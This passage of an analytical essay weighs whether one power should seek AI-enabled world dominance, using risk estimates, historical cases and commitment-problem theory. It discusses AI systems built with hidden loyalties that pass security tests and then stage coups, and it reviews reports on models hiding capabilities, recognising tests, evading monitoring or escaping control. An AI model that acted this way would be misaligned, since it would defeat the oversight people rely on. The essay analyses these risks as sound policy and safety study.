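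On the second route, AI systems are secretly loyal to someone other than their apparent owner. A chief executive might tell a company's AI researchers to hide such a loyalty in the next generation of systems, which could then pass it on to their successors. Military robots with a hidden loyalty might pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. Because a few compromised systems can be copied many times, one act of sabotage could affect a whole workforce. A conspirator who relied on people would have to recruit them one at a time, and any of them might reveal the plot.

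The third route is exclusive access. A few officials or company leaders might have AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, while everyone else has nothing comparable. They could use it to gain power gradually until they could stage a coup.

These risks exist wherever advanced AI does, but anyone who seized control of the dominant power would also gain its dominance over the rest of the world, with no strong neighbours left to intervene.

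Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A state that dominated other states could still follow this advice if it kept real competition at home, but a company that dominated everyone could not, because no independent supplier would remain.

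In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future if superintelligence arrives this century and its controllers can make it do what they intend. Nonplus gives wide ranges for the estimate, which combines gut judgements with a simple model based on more detailed gut judgements. If superintelligence had an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment then had a 60 percent chance of success, this scenario would contribute about 11 percentage points to the overall risk.

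More than half of the 23 percent involves a head of government. The two biggest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, mainly because governments can watch companies and stop them, as MacAskill and Hadshar also argue.

This estimate should not be used directly in the break-even rule as the risk from a bid for dominance. It covers many possible futures, including some in which no democracy tries to dominate anyone, and a democratic bid might make one of the two main routes less likely and the other more likely. A small group might also rule well, at least for a while. But under the rule, even a small chance of permanent tyranny can make a bid a bad one. In the earlier example, with a 4 percent transition risk, any chance above 5.3 percent is enough.

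### Mistakes that nobody can correct

An unchecked ruler can also cause a catastrophe by mistake. To correct a serious mistake, somebody has to notice it, report it and get the people in charge to change course. Frightened officials may hide bad news, and a ruler whom nobody can remove may ignore it.

The best-known evidence is Amartya Sen's work on famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A free press reports hunger early, and governments that face elections have a strong reason to respond. India had no major famine after independence, although it was very poor. By Sen's figures, China's famine of 1958–61 killed around 30 million people. The government kept to its disastrous policies for three years. Local officials competed to report huge harvests, and at one point the government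 believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

Critics answer that many dictatorships have avoided famine too, and that people starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though on a far smaller scale than in China. Democracy also did less about chronic hunger. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine caused. There is good evidence that a free press and elections help stop sudden, visible disasters, but much weaker evidence that they help with dangers few voters notice.

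An AI catastrophe might be hard to see until it is too late. A famine takes months, while a misaligned AI system might take over in days. Journalists and voters would then have to act before anyone switched the system on, for instance by publicising a failed safety test. Suppose a ruler must decide ten times whether a new system is safe enough to use, and each time has a 10 percent chance of approving one that would cause a catastrophe. With nobody to object, the chance of at least one such mistake is 65 percent. If independent critics could stop 70 percent of these mistakes, that chance would fall to 26 percent.

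Having several powers helps only if they can see and stop one another's mistakes. If a single ruler with no critics had a 10 percent chance of approving a catastrophic system each time, five powers deciding independently could be more dangerous. Even if critics within each power stopped 70 percent of the mistakes, the chance that at least one power approved such a system would be 14 percent each time. Error correction is a reason to want checks on whoever makes these decisions, but having rival powers does not guarantee those checks.

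AI might improve the information that rulers receive. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that autocrats often choose loyal subordinates over capable ones, because capable generals and ministers are best placed to overthrow them. As a result, autocracies govern badly and handle crises poorly. AI could watch subordinates more closely or replace them. A system that counted grain from satellite images would have no career reason to exaggerate, so it might have shown Chinese leaders in 1959 that the reported harvests did not exist.

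Better information would not give a ruler a reason to act on it, though. A ruler who wanted to hear that a policy was working might also end up with AI systems trained to say so. Replacing ministers with AI also trades one danger for another. Human ministers can disagree, and one may warn the ruler about the others, but if every adviser is a copy of the same misaligned system, no honest adviser is left. Gunitsky retells a Stanisław Lem story in which a suspicious robot king has himself extended through his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but when he falls asleep, his dreams start to plot against him.

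Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression and doubt that it is as perfect as many people believe. If they are right, an AI-backed tyrant might be easier to resist than the coup scenarios suggest. But the same weaknesses could also lead the tyrant into a catastrophic mistake.

### If the dominant power is a democracy

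Much of this would matter less if the dominant power were a constitutional democracy, with elections, independent courts and a free press to expose its mistakes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitution would protect people with very different values. Katzke and Futerman themselves think a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States stayed liberal and democratic.

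Existing checks on power might not restrain a small group with a superintelligence. Courts and legislatures check a president partly because soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, but such a group might not need soldiers or officials. If the project were built quickly and in secret, the public would also have little chance to object in advance. AI systems that refused illegal orders would restore some of the lost protection. But somebody has to decide what those systems treat as illegal and make sure that nobody has given them a hidden loyalty, and a race leaves little time for either task.

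AI might also strengthen democracy. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. But knowing that a leader has lied helps only if people can still remove them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that automation could weaken voters' influence too, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens.

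A democracy that seeks dominance may also prevent a worse power from gaining it. Suppose an autocracy would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of permanently dominating the world, and a democratic bid for dominance would cut this to 3 percent. The bid then makes permanent tyranny less likely only if it adds less than seven percentage points to the chance that the democracy's own leaders seize power permanently. nonplus lists an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company as one of the two biggest routes to extreme concentration of power, so nobody can assume that the added risk is small.

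Even a healthy democracy answers mainly to its own voters. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when Britain ruled India. Britain had a parliament and a lively press, but Bengalis could not vote for the government in London, which could have sent more grain. Sen's argument therefore offers little reassurance to foreigners living under a dominant democracy, whose institutions might save its own citizens from a famine or a reckless AI experiment but do much less for everyone else.

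### Coups and wars among rivals

Multipolar worlds also have coups and wars. Any country with advanced AI could suffer an AI-enabled coup, so a coup somewhere becomes more likely as more countries get advanced AI. If two powers each have an independent 10 percent chance of a coup, the chance of at least one coup is 19 percent, but the chance that both powers have one is only 1 percent. With a single dominant power facing the same 10 percent risk, a coup would be less likely but would put the whole world under one group. Having two powers is less of an advantage if both buy military AI from companies whose systems share a hidden flaw.

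For a second power to make the world safer, it must also be able to contain a tyrant in the first without starting a catastrophic war. Hitler dismantled German democracy within months of taking office in 1933. Other great powers could defeat him only because Germany did not already dominate the world, but the war killed more than 60 million people. A similar war between states with advanced AI and nuclear weapons might kill far more.

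Rivals can sometimes correct one another's mistakes without fighting. By the late 1970s, Chinese officials who travelled to Japan and Singapore could see how much richer those countries had become, which helped persuade China's leaders to change their economic policies. Such a change was much less likely while Mao ruled. The leaders were able to make it partly because Mao, who was most responsible for the mistaken policies, had died in 1976.

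## Checking risk estimates made by those who would gain power

A government or company that hopes to become the dominant power has a reason to overestimate *m*, the risk in a multipolar world, and underestimate *u*, the risk in a world dominated by one power, because both errors make its bid look better. This makes its figures unreliable, but they are still worth considering because it may know more about AI than its critics do.

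The more likely a source is to raise an alarm when there is no danger, the less its alarm should change your estimate of the risk. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If an analyst with nothing at stake would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 10 percent of the time when it was not, that analyst's alarm should raise your estimate to about 69 percent. A company that hopes for defence contracts might raise the alarm 95 percent of the time when the danger was real and 80 percent when it was not. Its alarm should raise your estimate only to about 23 percent, though its interest in the contracts is no reason to go below 20. If the company instead said there was no danger, it would be speaking against its interest, and your estimate should fall to about 6 percent.

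### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. That December, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles ready for use by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought the number could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

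In June 1961 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. Air Force intelligence thought there were about 120, while Army and Navy intelligence thought there were only a few. By September, satellite photographs had lowered the joint estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, and the United States had dozens. The forecast of 500 was therefore about 125 times the actual number, and the Air Force's June figure was about 30 times the actual number.

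The Air Force ran America's bombers and land-based long-range missiles, so it stood to receive much of the money for closing the gap. But the Army and Navy were competing for the same budget, so a low estimate suited them, and theirs was nearly right. Nobody could have worked out which estimate to believe from the services' interests alone.

There were also honest reasons for the mistake. Analysts knew a fair amount about what Soviet factories could build but very little about what Soviet leaders had decided to build. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, but its first intercontinental missile was so cumbersome that the Soviets deployed only a handful and waited for better ones. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of U-2 spy plane photographs, but he kept that evidence secret. Kennedy's government learned in 1961 that there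 was no gap, but still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### How interested groups inflate a threat

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explains why states exaggerate foreign threats and then provoke the enemies they fear. A shipbuilder gains a lot from a bigger navy, while each taxpayer loses only a little, so the shipbuilder lobbies harder. Such groups are rarely strong enough to set policy alone, so they support one another's demands. In Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry wanted battleships, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia, and the army wanted plans for a rapid offensive. Few of these people wanted to fight Britain, France and Russia at once, but their combined programme helped unite the three against Germany.

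The coalition then has to persuade everyone else to accept the burden. Its members may argue that attack is the best defence, or that the enemy will back down if confronted now but will be unstoppable later. Outsiders find these claims hard to dispute because the same groups often control the relevant information. Leaders who repeat such claims for years can come to believe them, so they can exaggerate a threat without lying. Snyder thinks democracies are less prone to this, since the people who carry the burden can vote and the press can question the experts. The missile gap shows that democracies can still exaggerate threats, especially when the best evidence is secret.

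Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder when they compare the technology industry's lobbying over China with earlier cases of threat inflation. The comparison is reasonable, because AI developers know far more than anyone else about their unreleased systems and would keep most of the profit from contracts and light regulation while everybody shared the risk. But Snyder's theory explains why people might exaggerate a threat, and it can't show that a particular threat is unreal.

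### Who promotes the race with China

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, examines one such threat and doubts that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a similar argument, that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

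"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces who has used the story of an AI race with China and what they wanted. One of the co-authors summarises it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him about a privacy scandal that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively.

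Companies have also used the story against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Responsible Statecraft reports that Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. The AI Now Institute finds similar arguments in debates over antitrust and data privacy, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames talk of an arms race for deregulation at home. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto,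 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

Companies can use the same goal, American leadership, to justify opposite policies. Anthropic argues that the United States should restrict chip exports to stay ahead of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

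This is good evidence that people find the story useful, but weaker evidence that it is false, because a company that sincerely feared China would lobby in much the same way. Transformer accepts that some people who tell the story believe it. The story's critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded research groups that it says helped shape the Biden administration's policy of containing China.

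### Does China want to lead?

In July 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world leader in AI by 2030, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Zhang (2026) sees DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April, as part of Beijing's effort to build everything from chips to software at home. Days later, the Chinese government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China. Segal describes a decade of planning to move technologies such as AI quickly into the Chinese armed forces. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites an Australian institute's count, in which China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies.

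But a country can seek a lead in AI without seeking a decisive strategic advantage. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as it would need to do for a state project to build AGI.

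As with the missile gap, there is better evidence about what China could do than about what its leaders have decided. The evidence supports the claim that China wants to lead much more strongly than the claim that it is racing for world dominance through superintelligence. Some doubt remains, because a government with such a plan might hide it, and a Chinese company could reach superintelligence without one.

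The difference affects the break-even rule. If China would race mainly in response to an American bid, much of the danger of a race belongs in *t* rather than *m*. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls push China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

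### How far honest estimates differ

People who aren't seeking power also disagree about catastrophic risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) debated threats to humanity for months, but the debate did little to narrow their disagreement. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the median AI specialist. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, their estimates were about 2 and 12 percent.

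The institute later arranged for eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics to spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent among the worried and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. But the worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years and the sceptics gave 30 percent, so much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous.

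In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Both figures fall between these groups' estimates. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has put the chance of extinction at 20 percent, according to The Journal. He has an obvious interest in the subject, but his figure is no higher than the one the worried group reached after weeks of argument.

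These exercises predate AI's recent advances in research, and none measured *m* or *u* directly. Someone who says that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is averaging over worlds with one dominant power and worlds with several. Comparing those worlds requires a separate estimate for each.

### An outsider checks a developer's own figures

AI companies publish estimates of the danger from their own systems, and here they benefit from low estimates. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of a similar risk from very low to low. A company has little to gain from raising such a rating, so the increase deserves more weight than a reassurance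 would.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists ways these claims could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is the company's own AI, so the review may catch errors but would be worth little if Claude were misaligned.

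METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent its comments in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from models as of July was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

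The reason for a low estimate matters as much as the estimate. If good safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as AI improves. But if the risk is low because the models are too weak to do much harm, it provides almost no evidence about *u*, which concerns a dominant power with far stronger systems.

The October review was a limited check. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. In November, METR had much more access for an assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the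 evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

Some people doubt that METR is independent enough to deserve that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. People also move between Anthropic and METR, as Benton (2026) announces doing in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Someone with that background may be unusually good at spotting weak arguments, but an auditor of company accounts with similar ties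 would probably have to step aside.

A more independent reviewer would still lack good methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the tests. Publishing the evidence would let people with different interests look for different mistakes. METR's reviews show that even a limited check can reveal which parts of an estimate are weak, but these reviews can't yet produce a figure precise enough for the break-even rule.

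### The answer across a range of estimates

Suppose a fair-minded reader concludes that *m* is somewhere from 5 to 30 percent and *u* somewhere from 3 to 25 percent. These ranges are illustrative, but they are narrower than the disagreement among forecasters. Without any transition risk, the most that domination may cost, as a share of a free future's value, is as follows:

| | *u* = 3% | *u* = 12% | *u* = 25% |
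|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 5% | 2.1% | none | none |
| *m* = 10% | 7.2% | none | none |
| *m* = 20% | 17.5% | 9.1% | none |
| *m* = 30% | 27.8% | 20.5% | 6.7% |

The answer ranges from accepting a 28 percent loss to accepting none. With a transition risk of 4 percent, the largest acceptable loss falls to about 25 percent, and a bid is no longer worthwhile anywhere in the first row.

Biases too small to make an estimate look outrageous can change the limit a great deal. Near the middle of the table, each percentage point added to *m* or taken off *u* raises the limit by about one point. If the honest figures are 20 and 12 percent, someone who shades each by five points in favour of dominance gets 25 and 7 percent, and the limit more than doubles, from 9.1 to 19.4 percent. Someone who shades them the other way gets 15 and 17 percent and concludes that domination is not worth accepting at all.

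The extreme corners of the table may also be less likely than they look. Both *m* and *u* depend on how hard it is to keep advanced AI under control, so they probably rise and fall together. If both are at the bottom of their ranges, the limit is 2.1 percent, and if both are at the top, it is 6.7 percent. An advocate reaches 28 percent only by being very pessimistic about AI controlled by rivals and very optimistic about AI controlled by one power. There may be good reasons to hold both views, such as the time a secure lead allows for safety work, but the advocate has to give them.

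### Deciding without a settled estimate

One response to such wide ranges is to use imprecise probabilities. Philosophers who favour them think a person's evidence may support only a range, and that picking a single number within it would be false precision. On a common version of this view, you must reject an option only if some other option does better on every estimate in the range. Suppose domination would destroy 10 percent of a free future's value. When *m* is 30 percent and *u* is 3 percent, a bid for dominance is worth 0.87 and staying multipolar is worth 0.70. When *m* is 5 percent and *u* is 25 percent, the bid is worth 0.68 and staying multipolar is worth 0.95. Neither option does better on every estimate, so the rule permits both. A would-be ruler could not then tell everyone else that reason requires them to submit. And if people also have even a weak claim not to be ruled, that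 claim could be enough to decide against the bid.

Precaution means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. In this example, the bid's worst case is 0.68 and the multipolar world's is 0.70, so a cautious person would narrowly refuse the bid. They would accept it if domination reduced the future's value by less than 6.7 percent, though a 4 percent transition risk would lower that limit to 2.8 percent. Rendall and colleagues use precaution to argue that it would be foolish to ignore warnings about superintelligence even if they are probably unfounded. That is sensible, but it applies equally to warnings about permanent tyranny. Cass Sunstein has long objected that precaution gives no guidance when every option carries a serious risk and people attend to only one of those risks.

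Waiting is often better than bidding now or never bidding, as long as better evidence is coming. Suppose the two extreme cases in the example are equally likely. Bidding now is worth 0.77 on average, and never bidding is worth 0.825. If the world could find out which case it was in before choosing, the average would be 0.91. Waiting would be better than never bidding unless the delay destroyed about a tenth of that value. Even if the chance to bid disappeared during the wait, the world would be left with 0.825, which is still better than bidding now.

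Waiting worked well with the missile gap. Within four years, satellites showed that the Soviet lead did not exist. A government that had attacked in 1959 to prevent that lead would have started a nuclear war over a handful of missiles. Waiting may be riskier with AI. If a rival could become dominant in the meantime, waiting might be as irreversible as acting. If Cotra is right about how young the science is, the evidence may also not arrive in time. A state that says it is waiting for evidence should therefore pay for the research and inspections that would produce it.

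### Those who gain from denying a risk

Self-interest can also lead people to deny real dangers. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. AI companies and their investors have a similar reason to play down any danger that might lead to regulation. Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety rules that the greatest risk from AI is that China will win global dominance. He may be right, but as an American technology investor he has an interest in both stressing the danger from China and dismissing the danger from the technology. Nvidia earns more if the US government believes that selling chips to China is safe.

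A government that seeks dominance has a particular reason to deny the dangers of its own rule. Readers can easily miss the denial, because the government can publish a careful estimate of the risks from its rivals and no estimate of *u* without making any false claim. Those who warn about AI also have interests. A safety organisation's funding may depend on people taking the risk seriously, a developer that has fallen behind would gain from a pause, and a leading developer might welcome rules that keep newcomers out.

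An estimate may be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* complains that Dario Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic later moved the date to 2028. Readers can fairly ask why the date moved, but a forecast that slips by a year or two could still be close. Hashim, in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, thinks Amodei's policy proposals are so timid that people can easily dismiss his warnings as hype, and that doing so could be a fatal mistake if he is right.

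American intelligence overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, but for much of the 1960s its forecasts were too low. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. An Air Force officer who had predicted this in 1965 would have been right, even though he would have had the same interest in a large missile budget as in 1958.

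## Testing a promise that dominance will be temporary

A power seeking dominance can answer much of the worry about tyranny by promising to give up control once the dangerous period is over. If everyone could rely on that promise, *d*, the share of a free future's value that domination destroys, might be very small. But the power would have to keep the promise when it is strongest, and by then nobody may be able to force it to.

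### Why the strong break their promises

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two parties would both gain from a deal, but one of them will later do better by breaking it, so the other refuses. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other, and neither can threaten to punish a betrayal later, because the victim will be dead. A country that had lost its means of resistance would also be unable to punish a broken promise.

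The same commitment problem can lead a declining state to start a preventive war. In Fearon's model, the state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. A state that will still want to step down once it is strong has no commitment problem, but outsiders cannot identify such a state in advance.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a rising state can credibly promise. Such a state will never settle for less than it could get by force, so others can believe only promises that leave it at least that much. If the world's resources were divided into 100 parts, a state that could secure 55 by fighting, after the costs of war, could credibly promise the others up to 45. If AI raised what it could secure to 95, it could credibly promise at most 5, far less than it would give up by handing over its dominance.

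Powell's model also predicts when a rival would fight instead of waiting. Suppose both states are patient and war would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over. The rival, whose power is declining, fights if it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, it never fights, no matter how much its chance of winning is expected to drop. Because nuclear war could be that destructive, a nuclear-armed rival might let a leader rise peacefully even if it doesn't believe the leader's promise.

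The people who decide on a handover may have more to lose than their country does. Powell describes a faction that starts a war its country would be better off avoiding, because victory would help the faction stay in office. Leaders who expected to face trial after a handover might hold on to power for a similar reason.

Monteiro and his co-author Alexandre Debs doubt that the problem is so general. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, in Political Violence at a Glance, explains their finding that rivals who can clearly see a military build-up will deter it before it gives an advantage. Rivals who could watch an AI project that closely could demand guarantees while they still had some leverage. But they would have to see unreleased models and new algorithms, which are much easier to hide than missile silos.

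### Armies and workers that cannot refuse

Even where no outside power can make a ruler step down, the ruler's own soldiers, officials and workers sometimes can. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with automated armies and labour would need far fewer people who could refuse orders, which also makes AI-enabled coups possible.

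The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes a scenario in which the head of a superintelligence programme at DARPA, an American military research agency, decides to take over. The AI could defeat any troops the president sent, and the agency could ignore Congress, so a law requiring a handover on an agreed date would be of little use.

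A commenter on the essay thinks this overstates the danger. American military superiority did not produce stable rule in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. People inside an organisation leak, defect and sabotage, and its data centres would still depend on the host country for electricity and staff. These are good reasons to think others could dislodge an AI power in its early years, but they would weaken as machines took over the power stations and repair work. A long period of temporary rule would therefore give the leader time to stop depending on anyone who could force it out.

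### Why some rulers gave up power

The Roman Republic repeatedly gave one man emergency powers, and for three centuries it always got them back. *The Roman Dictatorship* (Devereaux, 2022) counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and none of the dictators seized the state, though the evidence for the earliest ones comes from writers who lived centuries later. A consul chose the dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, and could not choose himself. The dictator served for six months or until he finished a specific task, whichever came first. Dictators normally resigned early, as Cincinnatus did after fifteen days.

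Devereaux argues that these dictators had no means of staying in power. The other magistrates remained in office and could stop cooperating. A dictator could not make laws alone, and he did not control the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens. His army was a militia of voters, and he had only six months to win its personal loyalty. Big Think reports that the historian Marc de Wilde doubts that formal constraints such as the six-month limit explain the dictators' good record. That fits Devereaux's account, in which the limit worked because other people could enforce it.

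Sulla had the means to remain dictator of Rome. He captured the city with his own army in 82 BC and revived the dictatorship after about 120 years without one. The assembly voted him the office while his troops were massacring his opponents. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, explains that Sulla had no fixed term, that his acts had the force of law, and that he alone could judge when he had finished restoring the Republic. He still resigned, sometime between 81 and 79 BC, and lived undisturbed as a private citizen. Vervaet accepts that Sulla had always intended to resign.

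Sulla gave up his dictatorship, which shows that an unchecked ruler may step down but is poor evidence that people can count on it. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. About two months later, a group of senators killed him. They could still get close to him, but perhaps nobody could get close to a ruler guarded by machines.

The Allied occupation of Japan is a more recent case of a promise that nobody could enforce. In July 1945 the Allies said they would withdraw once Japan had disarmed and had a peaceful government that its people had freely chosen. The occupation ended in April 1952, although Japan had no army that could have expelled the Americans. The handover was incomplete, since American bases stayed and the United States governed Okinawa until 1972. The United States also had its own reasons to leave. Occupation cost money, and after the Korean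 War began in 1950 it wanted Japan as a willing ally. A state that could police another country cheaply with machines, and had no need of allies, would not have these reasons to leave.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry explains why the winner of a great war might limit its own power. The winner offers weaker states rules and institutions that give them a say, because it expects its lead to shrink and ruling by force is expensive. Weaker states accept its leadership because these institutions make the winner less able to dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such offers more believable, because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials. His main example is the order the United States built after 1945, which included NATO.

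In Ikenberry's theory, however, the winner restrains itself to keep leading, so the theory is more about softening dominance than giving it up. It also depends on the winner expecting to decline. A state that thought superintelligence would keep it ahead forever would have much less reason to make the bargain.

### Giving up the atomic bomb in stages

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up in stages. The plan began with a report by advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The authority would take control of raw materials first, and governments would negotiate when it would receive the American plants and bombs. In the section that appears in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the advisers admit that the American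 monopoly could not last, and expect the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. They also reassure Americans that if the plan broke down midway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which other countries had reason to find less reassuring.

Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later that countries should ban atomic weapons first, discuss enforcement afterwards,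 and keep the veto.

Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have let in inspectors and given up its bomb project while America still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, America would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some, as it was trying to do. America was also relying on the bomb to deter the Soviet troops who remained in Europe, because it was sending its own soldiers home.

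In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

A fairer schedule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on documents from Stalin's files, notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet position softened a little in November 1946, when Stalin let his foreign minister propose permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

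The American offer also had faults. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar argument about AI from Boudreaux, that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. A dominant AI power would also have less reason than the United States had in 1946 to make a generous offer, unless it too expected to lose its lead soon.

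### How reliable the promise has to be

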